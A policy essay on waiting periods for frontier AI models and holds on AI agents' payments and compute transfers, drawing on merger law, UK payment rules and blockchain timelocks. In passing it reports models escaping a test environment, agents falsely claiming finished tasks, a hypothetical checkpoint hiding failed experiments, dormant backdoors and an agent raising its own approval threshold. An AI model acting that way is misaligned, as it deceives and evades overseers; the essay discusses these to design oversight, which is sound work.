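### Ground lost to rivals and to China

A company that waits alone can fall behind. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

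Amodei also describes the six-week pretraining delay as "very substantial", which is hard to reconcile with Lifland's figure of two or three days. They may be measuring different things. The delay could postpone the next major product by six weeks, which matters to customers and investors, while researchers keep improving methods and smaller models that they can use once pretraining starts.

A law would impose the same wait on American rivals but would not bind companies in China. Amodei says American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from a gap of about seven months between public releases and adds perhaps two more because American companies hold their best models back for longer. Subtracting Gould and Bostock's 126 days from a seven-month lead would leave less than three months.

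ChinaTalk argues that subtracting the length of a delay from the American lead overstates the loss, because Chinese companies gain much of their speed by following American ones. They train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt methods that others have already tested, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should give them a lead of roughly 13 months. Chinese companies appear to make up about half of that lead through distillation. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and would slow down too. ChinaTalk therefore expects limits on the use of AI in AI research to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

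The same analysis is more favourable to holding back releases, since Chinese companies cannot distil a model that nobody outside its developer can use. A 60-day wait on internal research lacks this advantage if the developer may sell the model in the meantime, because Chinese companies could train on its outputs while the developer still could not use it for capabilities work. Better protection against distillation would help. Anthropic reports early evidence that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. But customers can still see a coding agent's actions even when the company hides the agent's reasoning, and ChinaTalk thinks coding is where Chinese companies have gained the most from following others.

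### Postponed benefits and stored-up work

Slower progress also delays any benefits that later models would bring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that a world without superintelligence is dangerous too, since 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares waiting to a patient putting off a risky operation in the hope of a safer one while the illness continues (IBTimes UK, *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, 2026).

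His figure gives a rough upper limit on the lives lost to a delay. If superintelligence prevented all of these deaths from its first day, a 126-day delay would result in about 21 million more deaths, roughly a quarter of one percent of the people now alive. In this crude count, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. The real loss would be lower because treatments take time to develop and reach patients. The count also ignores how many years each person would have gained, which matters a great deal to Bostrom, who thinks superintelligence might allow very long lives.

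So the disagreement is mostly about how much safer four months would make the world. The time should matter a lot to someone who expects researchers to solve alignment within a year or two, but little to someone who thinks the problem will take decades or is already solved. Under some assumptions, the best option in Bostrom's own models is to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before putting it into full use. A wait after every AI model instead spreads the delay over all of development.

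A delay need not reduce the benefits of existing models, since hospitals and drug companies could use a new model during its waiting period. IFP adds that people and computing power moved from the riskiest AI research could go to new applications or to defences against misuse, and that paced progress could still be much faster than today's.

Companies could recover some of the lost time by preparing during the wait. Researchers could write experiments for the new model and start all of them on day 61. The AI Futures Project sees a similar problem with a temporary pause on improving models. Companies might generate training data early and use it later, while people continued to find more efficient ways to run the models. Annawang warns of an "algorithmic overhang" if the law also halted training. Researchers would keep discovering better methods during the halt, and the next training run would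 use all of them at once, which could produce a larger jump than usual.

Computing power limits how much of the delay a company can make up by saving work for later. It can save ideas and data, but not unused chip time. If it runs 1,000 experiments a week and has 5,000 waiting on day 61, it needs five weeks to clear them, even if no new ones arrive. Saved work therefore offsets only part of the delay, and how much depends on whether the company is shorter of ideas or of chips. Saving work also makes the day the wait ends risky, because the company starts using an unfamiliar model on its largest backlog.

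### Critics who find the wait too weak

The bill from Representative Casar and Senator Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, according to Common Dreams (2026). Sanders compares the situation to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, calls the proposed waits "too fast" and says nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

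The estimates support Yoon on that point. Amodei argued in his September essay that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. If each day of waiting produces 2.1 days of delay, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days, and probably more, because longer waits seem to produce less delay per day.

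Amodei rejects a halt, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The agency could extend the 60-day wait, but that helps only if it acts in time. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks superintelligence could arrive by early 2028 without a slowdown. He believes that in many of the scenarios where the leading company has not solved alignment by then, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or much stronger limits within 6 to 12 months. Congress could easily spend that long on the bill.

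Lifland thinks the wait is promising but should be longer. He would prefer to pause AI research now and negotiate a slowdown with China, because he believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He still welcomes the 14-day version, partly because it lets a company practise this kind of limit before it needs a stricter one. That is a fair reason to support a small measure, as long as legislators do not treat it as the whole solution.

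### Critics who distrust the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to the power the plan gives officials. He thinks the whole plan would fail if the regulator did. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the people who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules in their own favour and keep newcomers out.

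This applies less to a waiting period than to other parts of the plan, because counting the days takes little judgement and the same 60 days apply to every company. The power to extend the wait is more open to abuse, because an agency could add 30 days for one company and none for its rival. An extension that covered the whole industry would be harder to misuse this way. If the law defined the frontier narrowly, the waiting period would also not affect newcomers until they built a frontier model themselves.

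Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project worry that the regulator will be too lenient. They argue that neither scientists nor officials can reliably judge how dangerous a model will be, so approving models case by case could let companies carry on as before with a government "stamp of approval". A waiting period could have the same effect if the public took the end of the 60 days as evidence that the model was safe. Lifland accepts that contested judgements about blocking models are unavoidable and that the power to make them brings many serious problems. He still prefers to give that power to the government, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

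Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, doubts that Anthropic wants such a regulator. He agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's essay, but notes that the one federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted would have let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has promised to make the new principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing that promise by writing the strong bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

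## Setting the start, length, expiry and exceptions of the wait

Anyone drafting a waiting period for AI models has to decide when it starts, how long it lasts, what the company may do in the meantime and what happens when it ends. Congress made these choices for company mergers in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Annawang made many of them for AI models in her proposal of 11 November 2026, which she presents as her own view, not her employer's.

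### The merger clock

For most mergers that the Act covers, both buyer and seller file forms with data about their businesses, according to the FTC, which administers the programme. The wait starts once the filing is complete and lasts 30 days, or 15 if the deal is a cash tender offer (a cash offer made directly to shareholders) or arises from a bankruptcy. Either the FTC or the Department of Justice reviews the deal and can end the wait early, let it expire, or send both companies a "second request" for more documents and data.

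After a second request, the companies cannot close until they have substantially complied with it and then waited again, typically for another 30 days. Suppose two companies complete their filing on 1 March, receive a second request on 28 March and comply on 15 July. They could close on 14 August at the earliest, 166 days after filing. The 109 days between the request and compliance depended on how quickly the companies produced documents. *Merger Investigations* points out that the agency can also use this time to question third parties and analyse the evidence it already has.

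When the second period ends, the companies may complete the merger unless a court has ordered them not to. The agency can't block the merger on its own, so it has to negotiate a settlement or ask a federal court for an injunction. The merger therefore goes ahead by default, but an agency that still doesn't understand the deal by day 29 can send a second request and keep the companies waiting.

### One checkpoint, day by day

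Annawang would bar a company from using a checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until at least X calendar days after it files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the weights. Changing even one weight produces a different string, and nobody can recover the weights from the string, so a company can identify a checkpoint without handing it over. X would start at 10 and possibly rise to 90.

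Suppose X is 10 and a company files the hash of checkpoint A, which belongs to a model family that the rule covers:

| Day | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company files A's hash | Staff may test A for safety and continue training it |
| 3 | A researcher wants A to write code for the next model | She has to use an older model that has completed its wait |
| 4 | Further training has turned A into B, and the company files B's hash | B's wait will end on day 14 |
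| 6 | Tests show that A sometimes hides failed experiments from its users | Engineers start work on a repair |
| 8 | The company files the hash of the repaired version, C | C's wait will end on day 18 |
| 10 | A's wait ends | Researchers may use A, including its fault |
| 18 | C's wait ends | Researchers may use the repaired version |

The company is allowed to use the faulty version eight days before the repaired one, because the basic rule counts days and does not require a checkpoint to pass its tests. A company in a hurry might start with A instead of waiting for C, as a careful one would. A drafter could fix this by pausing the waiting period when testers find a serious fault. Letting a version with a small repair keep some of the time already served would also help, though somebody would have to judge whether the repair was small.

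The company can also file a new hash every few days. After the first ten days, its researchers would then receive a steady supply of checkpoints, each about ten days old, and the wait would no longer interrupt research.

Annawang considered forbidding companies from training the next checkpoint until the wait ends. She rejected this partly because companies would respond by saving fewer checkpoints for testing. Under her rule, companies benefit from filing early and often, which also gives testers more versions to examine.

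### When the clock starts

Annawang lists three possible starting points for the wait: the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the model the company eventually deploys. Starting with the first checkpoint gives testers the most time, but they may spend it on a model with different abilities from the finished one. Starting with the final checkpoint lets them examine exactly what the researchers will use, but every late adjustment restarts the wait, which gives engineers a reason to leave small faults unfixed. Using a checkpoint similar to the deployed model avoids both problems, as long as the company doesn't decide what counts as similar enough.

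The start of the wait should also depend on what the reviewer has received. A company can file a hash in seconds, but a hash doesn't show what the model can do. If an outside evaluator gets access to the model only on day 8 of 10, most of the wait is useless. Under the merger rule, an incomplete filing does not start the 30-day wait. An AI wait could likewise start when the evaluator has a working copy of the model, enough computing power to test it and the company's own test results.

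The choice between calendar days and working days matters when the wait is short. Under a wait of ten calendar days, a company that filed on 23 December 2026 could start using its checkpoint on 2 January, which would give its American reviewers five working days.

### Fixed and conditional waits

GitHub, which hosts software projects, based the length of a similar hold on how quickly people find malicious releases. Its Dependabot tool proposes updates to the outside code that a project relies on. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub delays version updates so malware gets caught first* (2026), Dependabot now holds ordinary updates until at least three days after publication. In a review of 21 well-known attacks, people caught the malicious version within hours each time, so a short hold would have blocked most of the attacks.

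That reasoning is hard to apply to AI models. During GitHub's three-day hold, other people can examine the new code, but only an AI company and its chosen evaluators can examine its unreleased model. GitHub's product manager also admits that the hold does little against dormant backdoors. A model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave would pose the same problem.

The time that evaluators usually need is a better guide. Miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard, gives the same figure for substantially novel systems. Twenty business days is four weeks, twice as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait and nearly three times annawang's initial ten days.

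METR received access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. It worked on the evaluation for about three weeks and shared preliminary results six days before the release. A 60-day wait would have left another month to fix any problems and test again. But some investigations take longer than 60 days. METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic ran for 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches.

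A rule can make the wait last until the company meets a condition, rather than for a fixed length of time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such a system, in which the company runs its own safety reviews. A model has to pass one review before it moves from isolated research to practical work by employees, and another before its release.

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models in their internal research, a condition that outsiders could observe more easily. A government hold on a model's release would then keep it out of research too. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions a recent case, in which the US government used export controls to delay Claude Fable. The danger in Brinton's rule is that a company could end its own wait by releasing the model, so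 it might release a model too risky to sell because its researchers wanted to use it.

A fixed minimum works well together with a condition. Nobody could approve the model before day 60, however confident they were, and the company would still need an approval after that. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends such conditions for a hypothetical government-run project to build human-level AI. At each stage, the staff would have to present a safety case, a documented argument that it is safe to continue. The combination takes longer than either rule alone, and it needs a reviewer who is able to give approval.

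### Use during the wait

Annawang's exemption for safety testing is narrower than Anthropic's, which also covers alignment and security research. A narrow exemption is easier to enforce because an auditor who finds the model writing ordinary research code can tell that the company has broken the rule. But it also prevents the security team from using a new model to look for weaknesses in the company's servers that the old one missed.

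Safety testing can cause harm too. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an environment built for testing them, so a wait that allowed only tests would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI has since concluded that it cannot rely on isolation alone. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has some of its strongest models try to break out, to test the barriers. A waiting-period law should therefore set conditions for the tests, such as no internet connection and no access to other systems.

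### Extending and shortening the wait

Under merger law, the agency can extend the first wait only by sending a formal list of what it still needs. If an AI agency similarly had to name the unfinished test and the date it expected a result, a company could dispute a pointless extension, and a court could check whether the agency treated rivals differently.

A time limit on extensions also protects companies, but it can make the power to stop a model too weak. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticises the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress because orders to stop a model would expire after 45 days. The government would have to prove its whole case again to renew an order. Suppose a court issued such an order on the last day of a 60-day wait. Unless the government won again, the company could use the model from day 105 even if it had fixed nothing.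 A drafter could instead keep the order in force until the company shows it has removed the danger.

Merger law also allows the wait to end early, which spares harmless deals a delay. According to Legal 500, the agencies end it early only if they determine that a deal is unlikely to lessen competition. They announced a temporary suspension of early endings on 4 February 2021, and it was still in force in September 2022. They have since resumed early endings, and PolicyRisk's *FTC Grants Early Merger Approvals to Several Companies* (2026) reports several from March 2026. A company that plans its schedule around an early ending therefore takes a risk.

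A waiting period for an AI decision should end early only if its sole purpose is review. Once reviewers are satisfied that a small upgrade is harmless, they gain nothing from waiting another month and could use the time to review a riskier model. But if the wait is also meant to slow AI progress, it has to run its full length, even when the model is safe.

### When time runs out

The effect of a waiting period depends heavily on what happens by default when it expires. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June 2026, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, within a deadline set by law. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked time, staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026) marks up the blueprint in detail in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security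 and Technology, and objects that the rule would constrain companies least when CAISI was most overloaded.

Even if CAISI finished on time, it could only recommend changes. The company would have to publish the findings and its response, and would remain liable for severe harm. Khan thinks this is workable for most of the framework but not for catastrophes, because suing a company afterwards would not undo the harm.

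A reasonable argument for OpenAI's default is that if models stayed blocked until the agency acted, a government could stop a company's product by doing nothing, without giving a reason that a court could examine. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim. The blueprint would also make evaluation mandatory only after CAISI had built up enough expertise and capacity, though an agency that starts with enough staff can later fall behind.

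A small shortage of review staff can undermine a waiting period. Suppose five companies each submit six models a year, and each review takes one team 40 days of a 60-day wait. Four teams could complete about 36 reviews a year, enough for all 30 models. Three teams could complete only about 27, or nine-tenths of the number needed. If they took the models in order, the queue would lengthen by about 35 days a year and use up the 20 spare days in roughly seven months, after which every review would finish after the wait had ended.

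| Default at expiry | Result with three teams |
|---|---|
| The company may go ahead | After about seven months, every model enters use before its review is finished |
| The model stays blocked | After two years, a new model waits about 110 days |
| One 30-day extension, then the company may go ahead | Reviews start missing the final deadline after about 17 months |

The agency could avoid the queue by leaving about three models a year unreviewed, preferably the least worrying ones. Khan suggests funding that keeps up with the number of evaluations, or a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission. In this example, the extension gives the agency ten more months to hire a fourth team, but doesn't solve the problem if the agency never hires one.

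Money may not be enough to solve it either. Khan estimates a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, more than the minimum IFP recommends. She expects the agency to struggle mainly with hiring experts, whom AI companies can pay far more, and with setting up computers for classified work. Ordinary computing power is a smaller problem because testing a model takes much less of it than training does.

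In the investigation of OpenAI's July incident, three outside researchers had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An agency with few reviewers and a deadline would be tempted to work the same way.

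### Emergencies

Annawang would let the auditor release one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a specific incident. In her example, a model is already causing damage and its developer has just trained a patched version that could counter it. A competitor's progress would not qualify, however urgent it seemed to the company. After an early release, a standards or legislative body would have a set number of days to confirm or revoke it.

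Suppose that while checkpoint A is waiting, an older model starts attacking outside servers on day 7, and only A is good enough to stop it. The auditor could give A to the response team that afternoon, while everyone else waited until day 10. If the confirming body had ten days to decide, the ordinary wait would end before it answered. Confirmation therefore has to take much less time than the wait. A slow decision would matter more with a 90-day wait, because the team could use an unreviewed model for weeks under a release that the body later revoked.

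GitHub's Dependabot exempts a whole category of updates, those that fix a known vulnerability, and proposes them immediately. This works because a public notice identifies the flaw, so people can check that the update deserves its exemption. There would be no such check on an AI company that declared its own new model a "security fix". Case-by-case approval is safer for AI models, provided that someone is available to give it at night and on weekends.

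An emergency can also require a stop, for instance when a fault appears the day after the wait ends. Hastings-Woodhouse would let both technical staff and leaders start an emergency pause and give urgent warnings their own channel. She points to CRITIC, a US government system for sending critical intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

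### Penalties for acting early

The merger law imposes a civil penalty of up to $53,088 (as of 2025) for each day of a violation. Companies can break the rule without formally closing their deal. In January 2025, the FTC announced a record $5.6 million settlement with three oil companies because the buyers had taken control of parts of the seller's business before the wait ended.

The same daily amount would hardly deter a frontier AI company. Using a model 60 days early would cost about $3.2 million, while Tech Trenches puts Anthropic's recent stock-market offering at $81 billion. A penalty could instead rise with revenue or lengthen the company's next wait, for example by two days for each day of early use. The longer wait would remove the advantage the company had tried to gain, though a company that expected its next model to win the race might accept even this.

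Annawang would also penalise a company that wrongly claimed its model was not covered, but she does not specify the amount. Khan finds the same gap in OpenAI's blueprint, which describes how to detect violations in far more detail than what happens after one is found. She argues that detecting violations does not bind anyone unless the consequences are defined.

### Checking that a company waits

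If companies file hashes of their model weights, an auditor can hash the weights on a company's server and look up the filing date. Annawang's wording bans every checkpoint in a covered family that has not completed a wait. A company therefore gains nothing by altering a few weights to change the hash, since the altered copy has no filing. But companies often compress a model before they use it, which also changes the hash, so they would have to file the compressed copies too.

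The auditor still has to find the right server, and Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders currently cannot confirm that the system someone tested is the one people are using. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a partial solution, FlashProve, which produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much computing power per chip as running the model normally, so a company could not practically prove every reply. Proving one randomly chosen reply in a thousand would add only about 7%. Such proofs would show that the checked replies came from a permitted model, but could not rule out that the company was running a newer one on other chips.

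Usage logs could cover more of this work. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei's essay doesn't commit Anthropic to logging which jobs involved the new model, let alone publishing the log. A useful entry would record the model's hash, the time, the person responsible and the purpose. OpenAI already monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools, so keeping such records seems practical. A company could leave jobs out, but the auditor could compare the logged hours with the total hours the company's chips ran and ask about any difference. The stated purpose is harder to verify because a researcher can label a capabilities experiment as a safety test.

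Embedded evaluators can check those labels if they can read the code and talk to the people who wrote it. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they may see some checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation requires. This access covers much of what evaluators would need to check a waiting period.

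Their contact with staff is more restricted. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

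Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. If an engineer told Apollo that her team had used a model on day 6 of a wait, and Apollo had no log to prove it, Apollo could not publish the claim unless OpenAI confirmed it. A waiting-period law should therefore let evaluators report a suspected breach directly to the regulator.

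The engineer could also report it herself, but her protection would depend on whether the wait was law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that these laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. An employee who reported early use of a model under a voluntary wait would probably be in the same position. Under a mandatory wait, early use would be a violation, and the date of use would make it much easier to establish than a "severe risk", which Khan finds undefined in OpenAI's blueprint.

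A bill before Congress would go further by protecting people who report dangers as well as violations. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

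## Holding large transfers of money or computing power by AI systems

A company may finish a major new model a few times a year, but an AI agent that pays suppliers can propose hundreds of payments a day. A hold therefore has to start automatically and delay only the action in question, while the agent continues its other work. The same is true for an agent that requests computing power, such as several thousand chips for an experiment.

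### From request to release

Take the manufacturer's agent that wants to send two million dollars to an account the firm has never paid before. A one-day hold with a threshold of 100,000 dollars could work like this:

1. The agent submits a request with the amount, the account and the invoice.
2. Separate software compares the amount with the threshold, puts the request in a queue and alerts the finance director.
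3. The director looks at the invoice and the order, and perhaps phones the supplier.
4. She cancels the payment or releases it. If she releases it, the software checks the details again and sends exactly the payment she approved.

The software in the second step has to be outside the agent's control. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that a written instruction not to delete files is not a security control, because a model may ignore it or an attacker may talk the model out of following it. They would instead restrict the agent's tools. For payments, telling the agent to ask first would not be enough. Under a real hold, the agent could request a large transfer but not send one, because the payment system would issue the necessary credentials only after a release.

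The director also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't. So she should see the invoice and the supplier's account details directly from the firm's records. She also needs to know what happens if she does nothing, for example that the supplier will stop deliveries on Friday.

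The second check, just before payment, matters because the facts can change during the hold. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that even a short delay between checking something on a screen and acting on it can cause an error. During a day-long hold, the supplier might cancel the order, a colleague might pay the same invoice, or a thief might change the account number. If the amount or the account has changed, the software should start a new hold.

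A rough calculation shows why holds usually have a size threshold. Suppose the supplier charges 5% a year for late payment, the director's check costs 20 dollars of her time, and she catches every fraud. Holding two million dollars for a day then costs about 294 dollars, so the hold pays for itself if more than one such payment in 6,800 is fraudulent. Holding 1,000 dollars costs about 20 dollars, so about one payment in 50 would have to be fraudulent for the hold to break even. If she catches only half the frauds, both break-even rates double.

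The firm can use the same numbers to choose what happens when a hold expires without a review. If the director is ill and the payment goes out after a day, the firm has paid for a delay without getting a review. Keeping the payment blocked costs another 274 dollars a day in interest, which is cheap protection for a first payment to an unknown account. Blocking the firm's payroll this way would be less sensible, because a missed date would harm hundreds of people.

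### What else has to stop

An agent usually makes a payment as one step in a larger task. If every hold stopped all the agent's work, the firm would soon want fewer holds. Nannini and colleagues propose suspending only the steps that directly need the output of the held action, while the others continue. Once the reviewer decides, the software rechecks the suspended steps against current information before they run.

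Suppose the two million dollars is for steel, and the agent has four more jobs that night:

| Step | Does it need the output of the steel payment? | During the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Book a truck, using the payment reference | Yes | Stops |
| Send the driver's details to the warehouse | Yes, because it needs the booking | Stops |
| Pay the electricity bill | No | Continues |
| Reconcile last month's accounts | No | Continues |

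If the director releases the payment the next afternoon, the agent should check before booking that the truck it chose the night before is still available and that the warehouse hasn't closed for the weekend. If she cancels the payment, the agent shouldn't book the truck.

The rule has a gap, because steps can affect each other without passing data. If the firm has 2.1 million dollars in its account and the electricity bill is 200,000, paying the bill leaves too little for the steel. The software could avoid this by setting aside the two million dollars while the director decides. It needs to set aside computing power too, as two jobs that exchange no data may still need the same chips.

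Few firms could buy a system that does all of this today. Nannini and colleagues want the degree of human involvement to depend on the risk of each action, assessed with current data, and they say no existing infrastructure does that. Firms can already implement a fixed threshold, although it is cruder.

### The UK's power to delay payments

Banks already hold some payments that people make. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, often by posing as a bank or a seller. The UK changed its payment law in October 2024 to give banks and other payment firms more time to investigate these cases.

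Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a firm must normally get the money to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. It may now take until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the payer is acting because of someone else's fraud or dishonesty. The firm must establish those grounds, and tell the payer about the delay and the reasons, by the end of the next business day. For an order received on a Monday, the firm has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds and until the end of Friday to finish its enquiries.

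The firm can use the time only to contact the payer or others who could help it decide, such as the police. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the firm must pay as soon as it is satisfied and may not routinely wait until the fourth day. During the delay, the money stays in the payer's account and earns interest, but the payer can't spend it. The firm must cover interest and late charges that the delay directly causes, but not a missed investment opportunity.

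This hold depends on suspicion, whatever the amount, so a fraudster has no threshold to stay below. But somebody has to notice something suspicious within about a day. The FCA warns that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious, since even customers with regular habits sometimes make one.

The rule would not cover most ordinary mistakes by an AI agent. It could apply if the manufacturer's agent paid a forged invoice, but not if the agent paid an honest supplier ten times too much, because there would be no fraud to suspect. The rule also covers only sterling payments within the UK, and a larger business can agree with its payment firm that it won't apply. A company that relies on its bank to catch its agent's errors should therefore check its contract.

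When the four days are up, the firm must either pay or refuse. Some firms asked the FCA what to do if they were still suspicious by then but had found no further evidence. The FCA replied that delaying a payment does not change the terms on which a firm can refuse it.

Firms also raised two practical problems that would affect AI agents. First, a merchant may assume that a delayed payment has been cancelled and keep the goods, then receive the money days later. An agent could similarly mistake a held payment for a failed one and pay again by another route, so the system should mark the first payment as pending and block a duplicate. Second, a customer who trusts the fraudster may go to a different bank if the first one refuses, so a hold on an agent needs to cover every account it can use.

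### Whether the UK delays work

The public evidence doesn't show how much fraud the delays prevent. The FCA said in 2024 that it would collect data from firms and later consult on permanent monitoring. *Payments* (Blake, 2026), a Treasury minister's written answer from June, describes the power as allowing an additional 72 hours' delay. It responds to a parliamentary question about how often firms used the power in 2025 and how much fraud they interrupted. The question suggests that these figures were not readily available.

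Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) covers compulsory refunds for victims and the publication of data on firms' performance, but not the delay power. The delay power's effect on fraud would be difficult to separate from that of compulsory refunds, because the refunds began on 7 October 2024 and the delay power on 30 October.

Whether APP fraud rose or fell after refunds became compulsory depends on how people count it. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, notes that Frontier Economics found a £73 million fall in the first year of compulsory refunds, compared with April to December 2023. UK Finance itself reported a 19% rise in 2025. Frontier Economics dated each fraud by when the victim paid, whereas UK Finance dated it by when the payment firm closed the claim. In the first half of 2026, losses rose another 22% to £316 million, according to Infosecurity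 Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters Steal £660m*.

The increase doesn't prove that the delays fail, because fraud might have risen faster without them. A better test would compare suspicious payments that firms delayed with similar ones they didn't. The FCA already expects firms to record the grounds for suspicion, the length of each delay and whether the payment went through, so some of the data for this study should exist.

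A 2025 report by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) found that consumers will accept slightly slower payments to keep their money safe. Businesses may not accept a slower AI agent, however, since speed is often why they bought one.

### Timelocks on blockchains

Some financial services on blockchains use a program called a timelock, rather than an official, to delay decisions. The people who hold a service's tokens vote on changes to its software or on spending from its treasury. The timelock carries out an approved proposal only after a set time has passed, often a couple of days.

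After the vote, someone places the change in the timelock's queue, where anyone can read it. The timelock records a fingerprint of the exact instructions and the earliest time they may run. It rejects any attempt to run them sooner or to run an altered version. Many timelocks also let a designated person or group cancel a queued change, and some discard a change that nobody has carried out within a certain period.

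The delay comes after approval, so it serves partly as a notice period. Customers who dislike a change can withdraw their money before it takes effect. Others can examine the code and warn the people who can cancel it. In April 2022, an attacker took over Beanstalk, a blockchain lending and currency project, with a malicious proposal that had been public for about a day, and nobody stopped it in time.

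Two features of timelocks would be useful for controlling AI agents. The fingerprint ties the approval to one exact action, so an agent cannot change the account number after the director has agreed. In common designs, changing the length of the delay also has to go through the timelock. Without a similar rule, an agent with access to the firm's settings could raise its own threshold from 100,000 dollars to ten million and then send the two million without waiting.

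A timelock is less useful when the person who notices a problem cannot cancel the delayed action. It is also a poor model for decisions that outsiders cannot inspect, such as a company's pending payments or its plans for a training run.

### What current rules ask of paying agents

No law appears to require a waiting period specifically for payments ordered by AI agents, and no detailed proposal for such a law seems to exist. Existing rules and guidance mostly rely on limits and approvals.

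The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Nannini and colleagues interpret this to mean that checking afterwards is not enough for irreversible actions, such as financial transactions, if they leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system would then need measures such as a confirmation prompt before the action, an undo function where feasible, and automation limits that the customer can adjust. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action in advance.

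An agent that pays invoices may not count as high-risk. Nannini and colleagues classify finance agents as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, whereas paying a steel supplier mainly raises data-protection issues. In the example, the harm would be a financial loss to the manufacturer, which the Act's high-risk rules are not meant to prevent.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), interruptibility and human oversight. Holding a payment is one way to apply all three, but this international guidance does not specify how large a transfer must be to trigger a hold or how many hours the hold should last.

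Payment schemes for AI agents have focused on proving what the customer agreed to. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, a customer either approves a specific basket or signs an instruction in advance with conditions such as a maximum price. A price limit caps the loss from one purchase, but a customer who signs in the morning gets no further chance to object when the agent finds a match that night, unless the firm adds a hold.

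### Computing power as something to transfer

An AI company can use the same chips to serve customers one day and train a new model the next. Moving a large amount of computing power from customers to research can speed up the development of more capable AI without any money leaving the company, so rules about payments would not cover it.

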